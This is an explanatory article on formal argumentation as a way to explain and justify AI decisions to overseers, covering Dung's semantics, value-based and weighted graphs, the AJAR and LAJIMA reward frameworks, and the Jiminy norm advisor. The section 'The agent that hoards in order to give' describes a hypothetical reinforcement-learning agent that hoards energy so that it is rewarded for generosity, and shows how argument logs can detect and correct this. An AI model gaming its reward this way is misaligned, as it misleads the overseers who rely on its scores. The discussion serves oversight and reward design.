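# Formal argumentation for explaining and justifying AI decisions to human overseers

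## What is an argument graph, and how does it reach a verdict?

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting reasons. It represents each reason as a node in a graph, draws an arrow wherever one reason counts against another, and applies a fixed rule to determine which reasons to accept. Most of the field builds on a few definitions from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Researchers have since built such graphs for film recommenders, classifiers, planners and schedulers. The survey *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) attributes the appeal of this work to the back-and-forth form of an argument, which resembles the way people explain things to each other.

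An overseer is the person who must check, approve, correct or audit an AI system's decisions. Suppose one program manages a building's electricity on a small shared grid, and a second program has just classified the building's latest consumption as acceptable. The overseer must decide whether to accept that result, and she may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation tells her how the second program reached its result, including which measurements it read and which rules or learned weights turned them into an output. It is faithful if it matches the computation that took place. A justification gives her reasons for accepting the result, whether or not those reasons played any part in producing it.

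A decision's explanation can easily differ from its justification. If a magistrate tosses a coin and then writes a careful opinion for the side that won, the opinion may justify the ruling, but the coin toss explains it. Conversely, a faithful account of how a broken meter produced a verdict explains the verdict without justifying it.

An argument graph can serve both purposes when the system computes its decision from the graph. Čyras and colleagues call such explanations intrinsic, and distinguish them from post-hoc explanations, which researchers derive from a system that did not use argumentation. A post-hoc explanation may represent that system completely or only approximately, and its graph can contain good reasons that the system never used. Even an intrinsic graph covers only the part of the system that runs on it. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput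 uses argument graphs to judge the behaviour of learning programs, but declines to call the method an explanation technique "per se". Someone could, however, use the arguments to build an explanation of what the programs learned.

### Dung's framework

An argument graph in Dung's sense consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. An attack from A to B means that accepting A counts against B. Whether an argument is accepted depends only on the attacks in the graph, not on what the arguments are about or how they were constructed.

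A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member. A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. A is then called acceptable with respect to S. A conflict-free set that defends all of its own members is admissible. A person who held such a set of arguments could answer every objection to them in the graph using only arguments from the set. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend, so admissibility alone does little to determine which arguments to accept.

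Dung therefore adds conditions on how much a position must include. A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. It is the most cautious of these positions because it contains only what follows from arguments that nothing attacks. Each definition gives a semantics, which is a rule that takes a graph and returns the arguments that stand.

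The definition of the grounded extension also gives a way to compute it. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. We start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly until the set no longer changes. In a finite graph this process always ends, and the final set is the grounded extension.

Chaput gives a small example that fits the overseer's case. It has three arguments about one user of the shared grid:

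- N: it did not consume too much.
- M: it consumed more than the average.
- P: it had been short of supply for several time steps.

M attacks N, and P attacks M. The empty set defends only arguments without attackers, so the first step gives F(∅) = {P}. In the second step, {P} defends N because P attacks M, N's only attacker, so F({P}) = {P, N}. M stays out because nothing attacks its attacker, P. A third application of F returns {P, N} again, so the grounded extension is {P, N}. The shortage (P) and the claim that the building did not consume too much (N) are accepted, and the charge of above-average consumption (M) is rejected. Argumentation theorists say that P reinstates N, because P defends N against M.

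The building did use more than the average, so M may well be true as a measurement. But it no longer works as an objection, because whoever drew the arrow from P to M decided that a preceding shortage excuses high consumption. The overseer can dispute that arrow or P itself. If the supply records show no shortage, she deletes P and runs the recipe again. M now has no attacker, so it is accepted at the first step. N then has an attacker that nothing attacks, and the verdict reverses. A decision is contestable when a person can challenge it at a specific point like this and have the system recompute it.

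The rule cannot check whether an argument is any good, as Dung's opening example shows. A speaker from one of two warring countries complains that the other government blocks negotiation by refusing to recognize his. His opponent replies that the refusal is mutual. The first speaker answers that the other government is a terrorist government. The first two arguments attack each other and the last attacks the reply, so the grounded extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments. He wins because nobody answered his accusation, which fits the old saying Dung uses as the theory's motto, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

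### Several answers, and what they cost

Every semantics named so far gives the same result for the chain of three arguments because the chain has no cycles. As Dvořák and Dunne explain in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, each argument in a graph without cycles either belongs to the grounded extension or is attacked by an argument in it, so the semantics can give different results only when a graph contains cycles.

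The standard case is the Nixon diamond. One argument holds that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, the other that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and each attacks the other. Since every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty. But each argument defends itself by attacking its attacker, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument. *Logical theories and abstract argumentation*, a survey of the links between such graphs and logic, describes an equivalent way to record these results, which labels each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". The grounded label for both Nixon arguments is "undecided", which tells an overseer that they are unresolved rather than rejected.

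When a graph has several extensions, one must also choose a standard for accepting an argument. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Even sceptical acceptance can admit arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. For example, if the two Nixon arguments both attack a further argument C, and C attacks D, then each preferred extension contains a Nixon argument that defeats C and so defends D. D therefore belongs to both preferred extensions, while the grounded extension remains empty.

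Dung also defines stable extensions, which are conflict-free sets that attack every argument outside them. Some graphs have no stable extension, such as a graph whose only argument attacks itself. Dvořák and Dunne point out that if there are no extensions, every argument trivially belongs to all of them, so every argument counts as sceptically accepted under the usual definition.

The table gives the behaviour of each semantics and the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether one argument passes, as Dvořák and Dunne report it.

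| Semantics | Number of extensions | Nixon diamond | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | exactly one | the empty set | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Complete | one or more | the empty set, and each argument alone | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Preferred | one or more | each argument alone | NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
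| Stable | possibly none | each argument alone | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The same is true of counterexamples for a coNP-complete problem. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still, because even checking that a set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete. The grounded extension is easier to compute, and Nofal, Atkinson and Dunne (2021), in *Computing Grounded Extensions Of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, give an algorithm for it whose running time is linear in the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

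Chaput chooses the grounded extension because it is unique and fast to compute, but notes that argumentation scholars have reached no consensus on which semantics to use. The choice suits a system that must return one answer many thousands of times, but is less suitable for graphs full of mutual attacks. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that cycles, symmetric attacks and self-attacks can lead the grounded extension to undesired behaviour, and recommends preferred semantics for such graphs. Since the semantics can change a verdict, an overseer who receives a list of accepted arguments needs to know which semantics produced it.

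She should also read "justified" with care. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, follow a common usage in which an argument is sceptically justified if it belongs to every preferred extension and credulously justified if it belongs to at least one. Either status depends only on which arguments attack which, so it amounts to a justification in the ordinary sense only if the arguments are true and the attacks are reasonable.

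### Arguments for and against a decision

Dung's definitions don't connect accepted arguments to choices. Amgoud and Prade (2009), in *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, provide a two-step method for doing so. The method first builds arguments about what is the case and about the available options, and evaluates them all with a Dung-style acceptability semantics. It then compares the options in pairs, using a decision principle based on the accepted arguments.

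An argument can favour an option because the option is certain to achieve a goal or to avoid something the decision-maker rejects. It can count against the option because the option is certain to miss a goal or to bring about something rejected. Amgoud and Prade treat goals and rejections separately because a decision-maker tries to achieve goals and avoid rejected outcomes, and has separate priorities for each.

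Their decision principles fall into three classes. Unipolar principles consider only the arguments for each option or only the arguments against. Bipolar principles consider both. Non-polar principles merge all the arguments about each option into one larger argument and compare the results. The choice of principle can change the decision even when everyone agrees on which arguments are accepted. Suppose option X has three accepted arguments for it and two against, while option Y has one for it and none against. A principle that counts only arguments in favor selects X, one that counts only arguments against selects Y, and one that subtracts the second count from the first gives a tie. So even after checking every node and arrow, an overseer can't check the decision without seeing which principle was used.

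Chaput adapts the scheme to assess a single action that an agent has already taken. There are no options to compare, and the designer marks each argument as for the action, against it, or neutral. A neutral argument can still attack others, as the argument about the shortage does.

### Whose values decide?

Many disputes persist after all the arguments have been heard because the parties rank values differently. The chapter *Value-based Argumentation* describes this difficulty using a dilemma like the Nixon diamond, where grounded semantics accepts neither side and preferred semantics permits either but offers no reason to pick one. Bench-Capon (2002), in *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, responds by letting the outcome of an attack depend on the values at stake. His later article *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* explains the motive for this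 approach, which is that in practical disagreements it is often impossible to show that either party is wrong, and the role of argument is then to persuade.

A value-based framework adds to Dung's graph a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences, each of which is a complete ranking of the values. An attack from A on B succeeds for a given audience unless that audience ranks B's value above A's. Removing the unsuccessful attacks leaves an ordinary argument graph.

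Modgil and Bench-Capon give an example with three arguments. L promotes life, while P1 and P2 promote property. P1 attacks L, L attacks P2, and P2 attacks P1. In a plain Dung graph, the only preferred extension of this cycle is empty, but once an audience ranks the two values, L is accepted whichever value comes first. If life comes first, P1's attack on L fails and L defeats P2, the only attacker of P1, so the result is {L, P1}. If property comes first, L's attack on P2 fails and P2 defeats P1, the only attacker of L, so the result is {L, P2}.

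Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it stands for every audience, as L does, and subjectively acceptable if it stands for at least one. An overseer can therefore learn whether a conclusion depends on a ranking of values she might not share, which she could not learn from a single verdict. Checking every ranking can take a lot of computation, though, because n values have n! rankings, which is 120 for five values and over three million for ten.

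Modgil and Bench-Capon doubt that the ranking is usually available in advance. Following the philosopher John Searle, they hold that people more often arrive at their preferences by reasoning than start with them. They therefore allow arguments to attack attacks. In their example, the BBC forecasts a dry day in London and CNN a wet one. A speaker prefers the BBC as more trustworthy, which cancels CNN's attack on the BBC forecast. His opponent replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, and adds that statistics are a more rational basis for comparison than instinct. The wet forecast wins, and the graph now contains the reason for preferring it. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that a graph whose preferences form separate levels above the original dispute can be translated back into a plain Dung graph without changing which of the original arguments pass.

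### Weighted graphs

All of these methods sort arguments into those that stand and those that do not, which is too coarse for many purposes. They also cannot represent reasons that support a conclusion without attacking anything. Bipolar frameworks add a second kind of arrow to represent support. This arrow has no single agreed meaning, and *Logical theories and abstract argumentation* lists deductive, necessary and evidential interpretations.

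A weighted graph, or quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), uses numbers to account for support as well as attack. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before considering its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters. If the graph has no cycles, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the conclusion.

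One widely used gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, and all the supporters into another, by the same formula. For strengths v₁, …, vₙ the combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

and it is 0 if there are none. Two supporters of strength 0.5 and 0.6, for example, combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Write b for the base score, s for the combined support and a for the combined attack. The final strength is

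- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least as large as a;
- b − b(a − s) if a is larger than s.

In one example, a conclusion has a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, so the conclusion's strength rises by 20% of the distance between 0.5 and 1, to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the supporter's and attacker's strengths were swapped, the final strength would be 0.4.

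Defence works differently here than under the grounded extension. If all three arguments about the building have a base score of 0.5, the shortage argument, P, stays at 0.5. M falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and N falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Without P, N would have fallen to 0.25. P doesn't restore N to 0.5 because the weakened objection, M, still lowers N's score.

The formula also ignores some arguments when others have a strength of 1. One attacker of strength 1 brings the combined attack to 1, so further attackers make no difference. If there is also a supporter of strength 1, the two sides cancel and the conclusion keeps its base score, even if the remaining arguments strongly favor one side. A weighted graph thus gives the overseer more to inspect and question, since some person or program had to supply every base score.

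### Learning from rewards

Several of the systems that use these graphs are learning agents, so following them requires a few terms from reinforcement learning. Alcaraz describes reinforcement learning as training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, which is whatever it perceives of its surroundings. It takes an action, moves to a new state, and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the action was. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training looks for the policy that yields the most reward over the long run, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight than immediate ones.

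Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the method moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Once the estimates settle, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state. The reward usually comes from a formula that a designer wrote, but a program can also compute it from an argument graph. Either way, the agent receives only the resulting number and does not use the reasons behind it.

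## How can an argument graph set and justify a reward?

AJAR (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning) is a framework that computes a learning agent's rewards from argument graphs. Benoît Alcaraz worked on a first version for a master's thesis in 2021, and Rémy Chaput described and tested it in his doctoral thesis in 2022. In *AJAR*, Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues (2023) then released the code with a simulated electricity grid to run it on. The framework relies on judging agents, which are programs that assess another agent's action and return a reward. Each judging agent covers a single moral value and uses its own argument graph.

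*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* explains that designers need a learning algorithm because they can't list the right action for every state. An action that looks almost perfect now may lead to states with no good options. But designers can often tell whether an action already taken was a good one, so they write down what counts for and against an action, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The usual alternative is a mathematical formula, which regulators, domain experts and residents may struggle to read or correct.

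In the simulated grid, each learning agent manages one building. It can draw on a shared local supply, store energy, give some away, or trade with the national network. Four judging agents assess it:

- Security of supply rewards it for meeting its occupants' need for comfort.
- Affordability rewards it for not paying too much.
- Inclusiveness rewards it for keeping comfort similar across buildings.
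- Environmental sustainability discourages it from trading with the national network.

### From a situation to a list of reasons

A designer writes each graph once to cover every situation. Each argument has a name and a condition that is true or false in a given situation, and it supports the action, opposes it, or is neutral. *Argumentation-based reward functions*, a guide to writing such graphs for the simulator, gives the example of an argument that the agent's comfort exceeds 90%, which is true whenever the comfort reading is above 0.9.

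After each step of the simulation, every judging agent assesses every learning agent in the same way:

1. It removes the arguments whose conditions are false, along with their attacks.
2. It computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
3. It turns the accepted arguments for and against the action into a score.

An aggregation function then combines the judges' scores into one reward.

The first step removes false arguments so that they can't defeat true ones. Suppose a graph has separate arguments for consuming at least 10%, 20% and 30% more than the average. If a building consumes 27% more, the 10% and 20% arguments stay and the 30% argument is removed, so it can't attack any others.

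Chaput (2022), in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, works through the affordability graph for a building that bought a lot of energy. The building reached very good comfort, kept a positive payoff and did not over-consume from the local grid. Its purchases activate the "Buy energy" arguments, which count against the action, but "Good comfort" and "Positive payoff" attack those arguments and so exclude them from the grounded extension. The three over-consumption arguments would have attacked "Good comfort", but the first step removed them because their conditions are false. The four remaining arguments are "Average comfort", "Good comfort", "Positive payoff" and "Bias". They include none of the graph's arguments against the action and two of its three arguments for it. The third, "Not buy energy", was false.

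An overseer can follow most of this. The building's purchases did not count against it because they provided comfort and did not leave it with a net loss, and she can dispute either reason. The label "Bias" is less helpful because it gives no reason. The environmental graph contains three such nodes and the supply graph two, and she would have to look at their conditions and attacks to understand what they contribute.

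The judges have access to the whole state of the simulation, including what every other building did. They need this to compare a building with the average, so residents' consumption data must go to a central program, though participants still can't see their neighbours' data. Chaput leaves open how to balance accurate judgement against privacy, and accepts that people's unwillingness to share data could limit what the judges can assess.

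A harder limitation is that someone must translate each value into conditions that a program can test. Chaput doubts that this is possible for a value such as human dignity, but argues that a designer can still encode the few aspects she can formalize, and that a partial version is better than none. That seems right if the designer treats the graph as partial. An overseer who takes a high score to mean that the agent respects human dignity will credit the agent with much more than anyone tested.

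### Five ways to score the same reasons

A judge must then convert the accepted arguments into a number, and Chaput proposes five scoring functions for this. Let p and c be the numbers of accepted arguments for and against the action, P and C the corresponding totals in the full graph, and m the highest value of p + c seen so far. The table first shows each function's result for a graph in which three of the four arguments for the action and one of the two against it are accepted. It then shows the results for the affordability case and for an action with no accepted arguments on either side. The "ratio" results use m = 4.

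| Function | Formula | 3 for, 1 against | Affordability case | No arguments either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | p / (p + c), or 0.5 if both are 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| diff | p/P − c/C | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| ratio | (p² − c²) / m | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| grad | 0.5 + 0.5p/P − 0.5c/C | 0.625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| offset | the smaller of 1 and (1 + p)/(1 + c) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same accepted reasons therefore produce rewards from 0.25 to 2. Some of this spread only reflects scale. "Grad" equals "diff" divided by 2, plus 0.5, so the two always rank actions in the same order. Other differences change the agent's incentives.

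"Simple" doesn't reflect any improvement once all the accepted arguments are on one side. It gives 1 whether there are three or four accepted arguments for an action, as long as there are none against. "Diff" and "grad" avoid this by comparing the accepted arguments with all those in the graph, but this can make a perfect score impossible. For example, the affordability graph has an argument for not buying energy, so a building that needs to buy energy can't get a perfect score, even if it buys sensibly.

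"Ratio" is meant to solve that problem by comparing the count with the highest count that has occurred so far. Chaput points out that this changes what a reward means over time, since a new record lowers the score for the same behaviour. A second problem is that the formula equals (p − c)(p + c)/m, so when an action matches the record, the score is p − c, which can be well above 1. *Source code for ajar.judgment*, from the published library, contains the same formula, so a misprint in the thesis is unlikely. Dividing by m² would keep the result between −1 and 1.

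The documentation page *smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.affordability.Affordability* describes rewards as typically between 0 and 1 but allows any range, so a reward above 1 is not an error in itself. It becomes a problem when the system combines several judges, because under "ratio" a larger graph can produce larger scores. The environmental graph has sixteen arguments and the inclusiveness graph has nine. The number of nodes a designer drew then affects how much each value counts.

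"Offset" has the most serious weakness for oversight because it returns the maximum reward of 1 whenever the arguments for an action are at least as many as those against. In the example with three arguments for and one against, accepting the second possible objection would leave the reward at 1. An action with no accepted arguments also gets 1. An overseer could therefore see a correct list of objections beside a reward of 1, and both would accurately reflect the computation.

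### Combining the judges

The learning algorithms in these experiments accept only one reward per step, so the system has to reduce the four judges' scores to one. Chaput compares the mean, the minimum, and his own method, called weighted random, which picks one judge at random and uses that judge's score as the reward. The probability of picking a judge with score f is proportional to 1 − f, so the values that the agent serves worst are the most likely to determine the reward.

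Suppose the judges return scores of 1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The weights are then 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. Weighted random returns 0.2 about 73% of the time, 0.8 about 18% and 0.9 about 9%, and never returns the perfect score of 1. The table shows each method's result before and after the agent improves the third score to 0.9.

| Aggregation | Scores 1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | Scores 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 |
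|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted random (average over many draws) | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Any improvement raises a reward based on the mean, but an agent can make up for neglecting one value by doing well on the others. With the minimum, the agent can raise its reward only by improving on the value it serves worst. Once another value becomes the lowest, the agent has to improve on that one instead.

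A reward set to the minimum score gets stuck if one score can't rise. Chaput noticed this in some cases, and gives the example of a badly designed graph that never yields more than 0.2. The agent may then double its score on another value, but the reward stays at 0.2, so the learning algorithm gets no guidance on the other three values while the faulty graph is in use.

Chaput introduced weighted random so that the reward would sometimes be one of those other scores. This helps when they are low. With the faulty judge at 0.2 and two others at 1 and 0.9, raising the fourth score from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts the average reward from 0.29 to 0.36. But the last row of the table shows the reverse effect at higher scores. Improving a score from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the draw less likely to pick that score and more likely to pick the 0.2. If the other three judges all reach 1, the draw returns 0.2 every time,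 whereas scores of 0.7 from all three would give an average of about 0.46. So when one judge is stuck at a low score, an agent can get a higher average reward by serving the other values only moderately well.

The printed formula also fails for some scores. If every judge returns 1, all the weights are zero and there is nothing to draw. If "ratio" returns a score above 1, that judge gets a negative weight, so a designer who wants to use "ratio" with this formula has to rescale the scores first.

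All three methods leave the conflict between values out of the graphs. In AJAR, unlike in the value-based frameworks described earlier, an argument about affordability can't attack one about inclusiveness. Designers can therefore add or remove a value without reconsidering all the others. However, no argument then explains why one value prevailed over another. The overseer can check the reasons behind each of the four scores, but beyond those she sees only that the reward came from an average, a minimum or a lottery.

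Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, lists this as a limitation because aggregation hides dilemmas from both the agent and the user. His alternative is to send the learning agent all four scores separately. The user states how far below the best possible result she would accept for each value, and the agent refers dilemmas it can't settle to her. She would quickly lose patience if every dilemma counted as new. In his thesis, an automatic method of grouping similar situations produced 1,826 groups over 10,000 steps, and more than half of them occurred only once. When the user set the boundaries of each group, the number fell to 42.

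### The agent that hoards in order to give

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted. In Chaput's example, an agent hoards energy at one step so that it can give energy away at the next and be rewarded for generosity. With an ordinary numeric reward, an engineer might see the sequence 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and suspect a problem, but she could not identify it from the numbers alone.

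The argument log, read in order, can show that the agent stores energy in order to give it away. At each low reward the accepted argument is "agent stored too much energy", and at each high reward it is "agent gave a lot of energy". According to *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, the library keeps each argument's status at the latest step and the share of all steps at which it was accepted, so someone has to save the step-by-step record. The shares alone would show each argument accepted half the time, which would look the same if the agent had stored energy for the first half of the run and given it away in the second.

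To remove the incentive, the designer adds an argument H, "the agent stored a lot at the previous step", which attacks G, "the agent gave energy". Suppose G was the only accepted argument for or against the action. Before the change, "simple" gives the generous step a reward of 1. After the change, both conditions are true at that step, and H defeats G because nothing attacks H. If H is neutral, no accepted arguments remain for or against the action, and the reward drops to 0.5. If the designer marks H as an argument against the action, the reward drops to 0.

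Whether this works depends on the scoring function. Under "offset", an action with no arguments on either side scores 1, so the neutral version of H removes the credit from the graph but leaves the reward unchanged. To lower the reward to 0.5, the designer has to mark H as an objection.

The designer also has to put H in the inclusiveness graph, because attacks can't cross between graphs and the published graphs place the arguments about giving energy under inclusiveness and those about storing it under environmental sustainability. H needs a record of the previous step, but the state in AJAR normally holds only the current action and its consequences. H will also penalize a building that stored energy for a good reason, unless the designer adds an argument that attacks H then.

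The repair also makes the log harder to read. The library records only arguments in the grounded extension, so the log now includes H but not the defeated G. To learn which credit H cancelled, the overseer would also need a list of the arguments whose conditions were true before the attacks took effect.

Chaput reasonably prefers this to rewriting a formula, since the correction is one node and one arrow, and a person who can't program could propose it. But he describes the hoarding agent as fictional, and the experiments did not include one. The method also requires someone to think of the relevant argument beforehand. If no node in any graph concerned storage, the log would show only that the building was generous every other step.

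### What the smart-grid experiments measured

Chaput tested AJAR on a small grid of 20 households, 5 offices and 1 school, and on a medium grid of 80 households, 20 offices and 1 school. The buildings' energy needs followed either a full year of hourly data or an average day. The learning agents used Q-SOM and Q-DSOM, two algorithms related to Q-learning that sort continuous readings and actions into a limited number of types. He ran each scenario ten times.

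In the default setting, all four judges were active throughout. In the incremental setting, affordability started alone, environmental sustainability joined at step 2000, inclusiveness at step 4000 and security of supply at step 6000. In the decremental setting, all four were active at the start, and all except affordability left in the same order at the same steps. Chaput switched judges on and off to imitate a society whose ethical consensus changes, requiring agents to adapt.

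The score was the average reward across the learning agents at the end of the simulation. It exceeded 0.9 for every scoring function, aggregation method and scenario. Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM in most experiments, and the difference was statistically significant.

These results show that the algorithms could learn from the rewards, including when the set of judges changed. The runs with minimum aggregation are the most convincing, because in them an agent can't reach 0.9 if it neglects any of the four values. The decremental runs are less demanding at the end, when only affordability remains.

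The scores are a poor basis for choosing between scoring functions, though, because each function uses its own scale. "Grad" is never lower than "diff" for the same accepted arguments, and a "diff" of 0.9 becomes a "grad" of 0.95 with no change in behaviour. "Offset" gives the maximum score even when the accepted arguments for and against are tied. Chaput observes that "offset", "grad" and "simple" seem to yield slightly higher rewards, but this doesn't show that they produce better behaviour. To compare the functions fairly, one would train agents with each and then assess their behaviour with one common measure, such as the inequality in comfort between buildings.

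Chaput calls the work a proof of concept. He did not tune the algorithms for the new rewards or compare them with standard alternatives, because he wanted to know whether agents could learn from such rewards at all.

The scores also do not measure whether anyone understood the rewards. Chaput suggests that lay users may find a graph easier to read and amend than a list of rules, but he did not test this with people. *Using argumentation to design reward functions* (Chaput, 2023) still lists how to use arguments to explain learned behaviour as an open question. The accepted arguments explain why an action received its reward, but not why the trained policy chose that action.

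### Logic rules, formulas and thresholds

Chaput's thesis also describes a related system, LAJIMA, whose judges apply logic rules instead of argument graphs. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021) first presented this approach. In a later journal article, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) report that the learning agents complied with the judges' rules even when the rules changed.

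A LAJIMA judge labels each component of an action separately, such as the amount bought or given away, as moral, immoral or neutral. For example, one rule is that buying energy supports the grid's autonomy if the amount is no more than 100, and another is that buying more than 100 harms it. The judge's score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels, or 0.5 if all are neutral. Suppose one judge labels three components moral, neutral and neutral, and another labels them immoral, immoral and moral. Their scores are 1 and 1/3, and the reward is the mean, 2/3.

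The two systems differ most in how they handle exceptions. In AJAR, a designer can add an exception as a separate argument that attacks an existing one, whereas in LAJIMA it becomes another condition inside a rule. The condition that equality of comfort is below 0.9 appears in six of the ten inclusiveness rules, so a designer who wanted to change that threshold would have to find every copy. Chaput also mentions Mycin, a rule-based medical program from the 1970s that doctors found hard to understand even though it could display the rules behind its conclusions. LAJIMA does have a privacy advantage, because its judges use only the observations and actions of the building they assess.

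LAJIMA's results were more uneven. When a single judge was active, agents scored nearly 1 on affordability and on security of supply, but about 0.5 on inclusiveness. Chaput concludes that inclusiveness is harder to learn, but the rules in his appendix suggest another explanation. If equality is at least 0.9 and the measure of exclusion is below 0.5, none of the inclusiveness rules applies, so every component is neutral and the score is exactly 0.5. A grid that had achieved nearly equal comfort would therefore receive the same score as one with an even mixture of good and bad actions. An agent can score higher only while some inequality remains for it to correct.

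The security-of-supply rules contain no immoral cases, so the judge that uses them can only return 0.5 or 1. Anyone could have found both facts by reading the rules, without running the simulation. This is a good argument for symbolic rewards, though it also shows that writing the rules out doesn't guarantee that someone will check them.

In both systems, a small improvement in behaviour may not change the reward. Chaput calls this weakness a lack of gradient, and ordinary numeric rewards largely avoid it. Suppose an argument counts in a building's favour only if the building consumes no more than 10% above the average. If consumption falls from 20% above the average to 12%, the building still gets no credit, and the learning algorithm gets no signal that the change was an improvement.

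A formula can reward every reduction in consumption. For example, the reward could be 1.1 times the average consumption minus the building's own. If the average is 100 units, a building that cuts its consumption from 120 units to 112 raises its reward from −10 to −2. The formula expresses roughly the same norm as the argument, and it is short enough to read. For a single quantity with a clear target, an argument graph adds little. Chaput notes that some technical aims, such as balancing production and consumption, are easier to write as formulas, and that AJAR could be extended to combine them with its judges.

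The published graphs reduce the problem by using several thresholds for the same quantity. The affordability graph has three levels of over-consumption and four of buying. The reward changes in steps, so an agent whose consumption falls from 27% to 19% above the average crosses a threshold, but a fall from 27% to 22% does not change the reward. More levels make the steps smaller, but they add nodes and arrows that an overseer has to read.

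Chaput suggests weighted graphs as a remedy. The judge could then add up the strengths of the arguments for an action and subtract those against it, so an agent that did well but not well enough would get partial credit. But weights alone don't make a yes-or-no condition continuous. The judge would still treat the buildings at 12% and 20% the same unless the argument's strength depended on how much each had consumed. The designer would then have to choose a formula for that strength, and the overseer would have to check it along with the graph.

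## How can conflicting views about a norm become a training signal?

AJAR keeps its judges' graphs separate, so it doesn't cover disputes in which the parties accept the same norm but disagree about whether it applies. A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. For example, a taxi company and the police may both accept a ban on stopping on the road but disagree about whether it applies to a taxi picking up a passenger. Before an agent can learn from such a norm, someone has to turn the disagreement into a number.

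### Letting the parties' arguments meet

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) designed a program that recommends actions to a device on behalf of everyone with a stake in the device's behaviour. Those people can't answer questions each time the device acts, so they supply their norms in advance. A stand-in program for each person then builds arguments from those norms and the device's observations.

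The norms come in three kinds. Regulative norms create obligations, and permissive norms make exceptions to them. Constitutive norms define what counts as what, for example that a signature on a document counts as a contract.

The main example is a smart speaker that collects data about its users and comes across signs of a grave danger to society. Its three stakeholders supply these norms:

- **The law:** the speaker must comply with the law, and a company doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
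- **The user:** the speaker should protect its users' privacy, and it should report grave dangers to the authorities.
- **The manufacturer:** if the speaker detects such a danger, it should collect data without permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there legally.

Jiminy first checks whether the stand-ins agree when each reasons alone. If they don't, it has three ways to resolve the conflict. It can pool their arguments, so that one party's argument can attack another's. It can pool their norms, so that a single argument can draw on norms from several parties. As a last resort, it applies rules about which party takes priority when. The table shows the recommendations at each stage under preferred semantics.

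| Stage | Competing recommendations |
|---|---|
| Each party alone | comply with the law; protect privacy; collect data without permission |
| Arguments pooled | collect data and report the danger; or protect privacy |
| Norms pooled | comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger; or collect data and report the danger; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Priority rules added | comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

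Pooling the norms makes this dispute worse. Together, the manufacturer's definition and the law's GDPR requirement support an argument that the speaker must comply with the GDPR, which neither stand-in could build alone. This argument attacks the one for collecting data without permission, creating a third consistent position.

Two priority rules then resolve the conflict. The law outranks the manufacturer whenever a device collects data, and outranks the user when there is grave danger. These rules cancel the attacks on "comply with the law", which can now defeat "protect privacy". Because "protect privacy" was the only argument attacking "report the danger", the speaker reports the danger. The argument for reporting came from the user's own norms, and an overseer can trace how it prevailed over the same user's wish for privacy.

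She can also see that the decision depends on whether there is grave danger. If there is none, a third priority rule puts the user above the law, and the speaker would protect privacy. Liao and colleagues treat the danger as a given fact to keep the example short, but they note that stakeholders could debate it.

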